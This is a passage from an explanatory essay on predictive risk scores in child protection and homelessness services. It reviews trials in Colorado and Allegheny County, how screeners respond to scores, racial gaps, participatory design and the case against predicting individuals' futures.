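It is also harder to tell from Northampton's results whether children were safer. A foster placement is a decision by the authorities that can be right or wrong. Fewer later referrals could mean less maltreatment, but they could also partly reflect the placements, since neighbours have less to report when a child no longer lives with their parents. Services could increase referrals, because they bring more professionals into the home who are required to report concerns. Hospital records like those in Colorado would help to distinguish these possibilities.

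The contrast suggests that an agency should identify which decision the score will inform before choosing what to predict. Predicting removal within two years may help workers decide which families need months of support, even if it is a poor guide to who needs a visit this week.

### Middling scores in Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a trial of a similar tool, from the same New Zealand centre, in Douglas County, Colorado. *Better Together?* reports slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the trial was too small to detect effects on what happened to children later. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which also randomised teams each day instead of households, so a family without a score in March could easily have one in May. The lack of a clear effect on children is therefore not evidence that the tool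 failed.

The trial produced an unusual record of workers using a score. The county filmed 52 team meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. None of the researchers had helped to develop the tool.

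Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to old records or particular risk factors, or lacked information about the circumstances. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which workers changed their decision because of a high score, but they did not find that workers resisted the tool on principle.

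Some of the middling scores may have deserved more attention. At the time, fewer than 5 percent of Douglas County children with scores below 9 went on to live away from home within two years. A score of 8 therefore meant that removal was unlikely, even though it sounds close to average danger. The screen also showed these percentages, as it did in the larger Colorado trial, but workers who focused mainly on the 1 to 20 score could miss their significance.

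The transcripts date from soon after the tool's introduction, and workers might have used it differently with more practice. The transcripts also don't show every effect of a score. If a score of 16 leads a team to ask who has custody, and the team decides to investigate because of the answer, the transcript will show custody as the reason. Colorado's larger trial suggests that this indirect influence can be important, so workers may make better decisions with a score even if they rarely change their minds because of it.

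### Evidence from rollouts and technical limits

Agencies often introduce a tool without random assignment, so researchers have to find a comparison group. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found one in a large county in the western United States, where software could display a risk score during morning screening sessions but not afternoon ones. They compared how decisions changed in the two sessions, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each for one person in one report.

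The method is known as difference-in-differences. In an invented example, suppose that before the tool arrived, teams investigated 40 percent of low-scoring families in the morning and 42 percent in the afternoon, and that afterwards they investigated 35 and 41 percent. The morning rate fell by 5 percentage points and the afternoon rate by 1, so the estimated effect of the tool is a reduction of 4 points. This estimate is correct only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool. It would be too small if workers learned something from the scores in the morning and applied it in the afternoon.

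In the real county, access to scores made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports and more likely to choose a less intrusive assessment for families they did visit. It had no such effect on higher-risk reports. The effects were small and faded after the first months. The study measured decisions, so it does not show whether children became safer. As in Colorado, the model had no information about the current allegation, and a decision that agreed with the score was not necessarily legally correct.

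Short trials may miss this fading, because workers may pay close attention to a new tool at first and then return to old habits. In the larger Colorado trial, when children were grouped by when they entered, the estimated benefit was similar in each of the first three quarters of the sample and absent in the last. But the researchers had little time to observe hospital visits by the last group, so the trial cannot show whether its benefits lasted.

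In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared Allegheny County's decisions before and after it introduced the AFST, using data on discretionary reports from 2010 to 2020. They calculated the scores that earlier families would have received. More than half of the county's reports involve a Black child, so Allegheny is a much better place than Colorado to study racial gaps.

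Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving white children, and 6 points more likely when the reports had the same score. The tool reduced each gap by about 3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. Most of the change came from high-scoring reports, where the software recommends an investigation by default.

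To check the result for removals, Rittenhouse and her colleagues used a control group of abuse reports that the county must investigate by law. The AFST played no part in decisions about those reports, so a general change in how courts or caseworkers treated Black families should have appeared there too. Adding this control group gave similar estimates. The result for investigations has no such control group, so it depends on the assumption that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. This is plausible because the rates for Black and white children had followed similar trends beforehand.

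The gap may have narrowed because the tool led screeners to investigate more white families, rather than fewer Black ones. Figures that Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues published for a shorter period show that screeners investigated a larger share of both Black and white children after the tool arrived, and that the increase was greater for white children. Whether this is good depends on whether the extra investigations were needed. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that decisions improved for both groups, citing lower rates of false positives and false negatives. But they defined these errors by whether a child was later removed from home, which is the outcome the tool predicts and which an investigation can itself make more likely.

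Two of the three people who wrote the Allegheny study helped to develop the AFST, and Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon sessions. Developers understand a tool's data better than most outsiders, but they have a stake in its success. Grimon and Mills were independent of the Colorado tool's developers, although they relied on them for the randomisation and the scores, and the trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein led. The trial's main outcomes were publicly registered before the results were known, which limits how far anyone's hopes could have shaped its findings.

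Tools can also fail to change outcomes. In Rapid Safety Feedback, a model identifies open investigations with a high risk of serious harm, and a reviewer then goes through the file with the caseworker. A 2022 evaluation by Parker and colleagues found no overall effect on repeat maltreatment. Haim and Vaithianathan describe mixed results across counties in the same state, with more investigations of poorer families in some and smaller disparities in others. A second review can prevent harm only if the reviewer notices something the caseworker missed and the agency can act on it.

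### Access to a score and a share in its design

All these studies compare decisions made with and without a tool, or before and after it was introduced. None compares a tool that workers helped to design with one that developers built in the usual way, so they cannot show whether co-design leads to better decisions.

The first version of *Better Together?* says that workers in the larger Colorado trial "contributed to the design of the tool", and the later version says that the tool responded to needs they had expressed. The same workers decided on families with and without scores, so their contribution cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups. It might have made the tool more useful, but so might the group discussions, the decision to leave out the allegation, or the workers' knowledge of what the model included.

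It is also doubtful that this was strictly co-design. The developers agreed on the model's inputs with the agency, though not necessarily with its frontline workers. The model predicted removal, as the developers' earlier tools had. The stated reason was that removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records. Workers may have influenced the display and how their teams used it without having any say in what the model predicted.

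A direct test would need at least two tools. A state could randomly divide its child-protection offices into three groups:

- The first group gets a conventional tool that predicts removal within two years.
- The second gets a tool whose target and display its own workers helped to choose.
- The third gets the same tool as the second, but its workers took no part in the design.

Comparing the first and third groups would show whether co-design produces a better tool. Comparing the second and third would show whether taking part makes workers use a tool better, perhaps because they understand or trust it more. Researchers would have to judge all three groups by an outcome that neither tool predicts, such as a broad measure of hospital visits. Using removals would give the conventional tool an unfair advantage.

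A trial comparing two tools would have to be large. The Colorado trial, with 4,681 children, only just detected a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between having a tool and having none. The difference between two tools is probably smaller. If it were half as large, a trial of the same design would need about four times as many children, or nearly 19,000, to detect it equally well. Randomising whole offices would raise the number further, because children at the same office share workers and local services, so each additional child there adds less information than a child from a new office would.

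An agency could test part of the question more cheaply by randomly showing screeners, for each household, either a score predicting removal within two years or a score predicting an outcome the screeners had chosen, such as a confirmed report of harm within 90 days. Because the same screeners would see both kinds of score, the comparison would isolate the effect of the target. It would not show whether workers who had helped to choose a target used the score better than workers who had not.

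## Who takes part, and whether to predict at all

Critics of co-design point out that even if screeners chose the target, the families being scored would have no say in it. Some add that taking part often changes nothing. Others think agencies should not predict individuals' futures at all.

### Who speaks for the families

The objection to relying on workers has three premises:

1. People whom a tool affects should have a say in what it predicts.
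2. A child-protection score affects the reported family more than it affects the screener.
3. Workers' interests differ from families' interests and sometimes conflict with them.

If all three claims are true, co-design with workers alone leaves out the people with the most at stake. The first two are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on how much workers and families differ.

Screeners and parents can disagree about when to investigate even when they accept the same prediction. Suppose a screener who fears blame for a child's injury would investigate whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10 percent. A parent who has watched an investigator search the kitchen and undress a child might think a needless visit is a third as bad as a miss, and so would investigate only above 25 percent. They would disagree about every family whose risk falls between 10 and 25 percent, even if the model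 were more accurate.

For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people. Most were parents whom an agency had investigated or caseworkers, and some were both. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 doubted that current risk models would lead to better outcomes, 5 thought they would and 8 were neutral. Both parents and workers said that agencies often punish struggling families instead of supporting them, and many expected risk scores to make this worse.

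People disagreed more about using scores to decide who gets help first. Most of the people who suggested this worked in or around the agencies. Some parents and staff warned that families who ask for help can end up being reported, so a score meant to direct help could become another way of watching poor families.

Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a tool that an American county had used for over two years to rank homeless people for housing. It predicts three outcomes within 12 months if a person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, and a jail booking. The researchers turned the county's technical reports into eight comic strips, each about one part of the design. Participants suggested their own choice in an empty panel before seeing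 the county's. The participants were four county workers, five people from non-profit services and twelve people who were or had been homeless.

People in all three groups doubted that the tool predicted the right outcomes. A county worker pointed out that someone who stops going to the emergency room every week may have become sicker and moved into a tent. A service provider thought the three outcomes measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people. A formerly homeless participant said the tool seemed to favour people who cause problems for others over people who suffer inwardly.

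Participants disagreed about race, which the model leaves out. One service provider thought a fair tool had to consider it, because discrimination makes Black people more vulnerable. Several homeless participants, including one who was Black, wanted the county to ignore race.

The table gives examples of what people in each group said, although many of these views were shared across groups.

| Group | What they objected to | What they suggested |
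|---|---|---|
| Parents (Stapleton and colleagues) | Judging a parent by neighbourhood or by other people's histories | Data that helps parents check an agency's claims about them |
| Child welfare staff (Stapleton and colleagues) | Extra blame for a worker who disagrees with a score | A tool that tells teachers and others when not to make a report |
| County housing workers (Kuo and colleagues) | Treating less use of services as less need | Shared records, so that clients need not keep repeating their story |
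| Service providers (Kuo and colleagues) | Low scores for people who have only just become homeless | Judging the system by whether people keep their homes and find work |
| People with experience of homelessness (Kuo and colleagues) | Ranking people for something everyone needs | More housing, and data used to connect people with other services |

These studies only partly support the claim that workers' and families' interests conflict. Stapleton and colleagues were surprised by how often workers and parents agreed. The four participants in one workshop all worked in child welfare and thought it would be best to abolish the present system, while several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it. But the workers had chosen to take part, so their colleagues may be less critical.

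Even sympathetic workers can underestimate their clients. One county worker told Kuo and colleagues that homeless people could comment on housing programmes but probably not on the tool. The twelve homeless people who took part criticised in detail what the tool predicted, its data and how it was used.

Parents may not represent their children's interests, since a child may need protection from the parent who attends the meeting. The workshops included only one former foster youth and one adoptee. To hear the child's side, an agency could invite adults who grew up in care and adults whom it failed to protect as children.

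People with less power may also keep quiet in mixed meetings. Stapleton and colleagues therefore ran two workshops for parents only, and Kuo and colleagues met participants one at a time and passed anonymous comments between the groups. Los Angeles gave people who had been homeless about three quarters of the seats on its advisory board. These approaches all add families to the process. The objection is no reason to leave out workers, who know what a screener can find out during a call.

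### Taking part without influence

A second objection is that co-design often cannot change the tool, and is worth people's time only when it can. An agency that asks for views and then ignores them gets free work and makes its tool look more legitimate than it is. Workers and families might then be worse off than if nobody had asked them, because the agency can cite their attendance as support.

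In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing". They note that people already do a lot of unpaid work for machine learning, often without realising it, such as when they identify photos to prove to a website that they are human. A screener who flags incorrect scores through a feedback box is doing similar work. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent and offering pay. They also warn that short consultations can end up being done for show, particularly where a city requires a workshop before approving a project.

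Scandinavian researchers developed participatory design around the 1970s to give workers more power over the technology they used. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how large American companies then adopted it to make better office products at lower cost, a goal they could meet without benefiting the people who took part.

Participation can also stop once a tool is running. In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, a service provider recalled annual discussions about which questions to include in the old housing questionnaire. The county held a few sessions about the algorithm before introducing it, but workers and providers remembered no follow-up. One worker said the developers had told her supervisor not to ask what went into the algorithm.

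British social workers describe similar experiences. Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, interviewed 13 professionals, five of them in frontline jobs. One had been consulted about a new system but said little of the advice reached the final product. Others said staff had little time to spare and little reason to give it after being ignored before. They suggested paying people who take part and training a few interested colleagues to represent the rest. Several also wanted families involved.

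Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, argue that this happens partly because some jobs have low status. They reviewed research on social work, home health care and school teaching in the United States, all mostly done by women. In their account, managers and developers misunderstand what these workers know, leave them out of the design and evaluate the tool in ways that favour it. Workers cannot refuse to use the tool, and they get the blame when it disappoints. Their expertise then looks even less valuable, so developers are more likely to leave them out next time.

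At a hotline, the loop might begin when managers assume that screeners are trying to predict removals. The managers judge the screeners' decisions by that outcome, find that the model does better, and conclude that the screeners need correcting. This resembles what happened in Allegheny, partly because Kawakami and colleagues drew on their own research with child-protection workers. But the researchers did not compare these jobs with higher-status ones. Hospital doctors also ignored their sepsis alerts, so low status cannot be the whole explanation.

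There is little proof that participation usually works, though the bad examples do not show that it never does, and the Los Angeles board did change its survey. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) note in their research workshop proposal, *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, that evidence linking participatory design to responsible AI is limited. They describe how Boston recorded the changes it made to project plans because of public input, which is a better measure of influence than the number of people who attended. They also propose writing participation into contracts with software suppliers, since most agencies buy their AI systems.

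Several arrangements would give workers and families real influence:

- They join before the agency signs a contract or settles on a target.
- They can propose a different target, and the agency must either adopt it or explain in writing why not.
- They can stop the project if it fails conditions that everyone agreed in advance.
- The agency pays families for their time and lets workers take part during their shifts.
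- Meetings continue after the launch, and participants see how often the tool is wrong.

The right to stop a project needs those agreed conditions, because workers might otherwise reject a tool that exposes their mistakes.

People outside the design process sometimes have more power to stop a tool than those taking part in it. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked an algorithm for identifying children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. Researchers also have to choose whether to work with an agency or independently. Stapleton and colleagues worked independently, so they could ask whether risk models should exist at all, but no agency had to listen to the answers. Researchers who work with an agency can usually influence only narrower choices, but their advice is more likely to be adopted.

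### The case against predicting individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of tools: those that use machine learning to predict an individual's future, so that someone can make a decision about that person. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers and agencies justify these tools by promising accurate, fair and efficient decisions.
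2. Seven flaws undermine those promises, and they arise from the ordinary steps of building such a model.
3. Technical changes cannot remove the flaws without giving up much of what makes the tools attractive.
4. An institution that uses a tool to exercise power over people must at least keep the promises it made for the tool.

They conclude that such tools are illegitimate by default, and that developers and agencies should have to prove otherwise.

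Four of the seven flaws are familiar from child protection: poor proxies, training data that differ from the cases a tool will score, conflicts between measures of fairness, and predictions that ignore the effects of a decision. A fifth is that social outcomes are hard to predict. Even in medicine, a widely used sepsis model had an AUC of 63 percent in an independent study, although its maker had claimed 76 to 83 percent.

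The sixth flaw is that people cannot easily challenge a prediction. Wang and colleagues cite an algorithm in the Netherlands that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, which led the government to resign. The last flaw is that people change their behaviour to suit the model. American officials once considered allocating donated kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, so patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys.

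Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 documents and chose eight tools to study closely, including the AFST. They chose widely used tools with serious consequences, so these eight may not be typical. They found some evidence of every flaw in every tool, but in 34 of the 56 combinations of tool and flaw, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial. They also list repeated referrals among the outcomes the AFST predicts, although Allegheny dropped that outcome in 2018.

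A score that a worker weighs with other facts is also a borderline case under their definition. They say that their criticisms apply more strongly the more directly a prediction determines the decision, so the criticisms apply more to Allegheny's default for high scores than to the mid-range scores that come with no recommendation.

The best reply is that workers still have to predict without a score. A screener who closes a report is predicting that the child will be safe enough without a visit. If the agency can visit only 30 of 100 families, somebody has to guess which 30 most need a visit. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement can be inconsistent and biased, and a parent may find it as hard to challenge a screener's hunch as a score. Several of the seven flaws therefore apply to human judgement as well as to scores. A fair evaluation compares workers who have the tool with workers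 who don't. In the larger Colorado trial, children probably came to less harm when workers had the scores.

This reply weakens the case for a ban, but an agency that introduces a score is changing how it uses its power, and it can still reasonably be asked to show that the change is an improvement. A model also creates a risk that screeners working separately do not, because one mistake in it can affect every family in the county. The Colorado result supports one tool in one county, and the next agency will have a different model, staff and families.

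The reply also assumes that an agency must rank individuals, which is not always true. Wang and colleagues suggest providing more of the scarce service, using simple published categories, or holding a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The invented agency could visit the 15 most alarming reports and choose the other 15 by lottery from 40 borderline ones, giving each of those families a 37.5 percent chance of a visit. The lottery would be more honest than ranking them if nobody can tell the 40 apart, but wasteful if a score could be used to distinguish them.

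Toronto's homelessness services assess what a person needs instead of predicting what will happen to them. For *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 staff and watched 21 at work. Staff ask what support someone needs immediately, track the documents required for housing, and later assess what help the person will need once housed. They update the record as they learn more, because many clients distrust the services and hold information back at first. A risk model trained on those early records would learn partly from the gaps where clients had withheld information. But assessing needs does not determine who gets a home when there are too few.

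All 13 of the British social workers opposed using algorithms for decisions about people's care, but several wanted AI to help them find suitable local services. One gave the example of counselling for an 11-year-old boy affected by domestic violence, which can take a long time to find because the details are on obscure web pages.

### Oregon and New York City

Oregon's hotline workers had a screening tool similar to the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The state withdrew it in 2022, and Wang and colleagues link the decision to published criticism of racial bias in the Allegheny tool. The pressure before the withdrawal came from outside the design process, as it did in St Paul.

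The criticism concerned Allegheny's algorithm, not Oregon's, and bias in a score can differ from bias in the decisions people make with it. In Allegheny, the racial gap seems to have been smaller when workers used the tool than for the tool alone or for workers before it was introduced. Oregon's tool could have performed differently, so Oregon may still have been right to act, but no one could tell that from Allegheny's figures.

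Oregon continued to use prediction after it withdrew the tool. It moved to the Structured Decision Making checklist, which parents can read and challenge more easily but which did worse than a statistical model in the Californian comparison. To learn whether Oregon's families are better off, researchers would need to compare needless investigations and harm to children under the two systems.

New York City has kept its tools, despite similar criticism. Defector reports that the original model uses 279 variables, including the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and whether a parent was abused as a child. Earlier contact with the agency counts even if investigators found no abuse or neglect. Parents in workshops held by Stapleton and colleagues objected to this use of neighbourhoods and demographic facts. The city's yearly disclosures about its algorithms give little detail about the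 data or how caseworkers use the results. The list of variables became public only in 2025, through an investigation by the news site The Markup.

If reviewers have time for only 30 files out of 100, an algorithm that ranks the files determines which families and children get a second look. The agency argues that its algorithms do not need public oversight because they only decide which cases staff review first. That is a good answer to the concern that decisions are being automated, but it doesn't show that the ranking is harmless.

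New York's model has a better target, since severe harm to a child is closer to what screeners fear than a court-ordered removal is. But the agency's audit found substantial differences between racial and ethnic groups, which it attributed partly to real differences and partly to bias. The scores don't show how much is due to each. The agency could learn more by also choosing some files for review at random and checking whether reviewers find fewer children in danger among them than among the files the model ranks highest.
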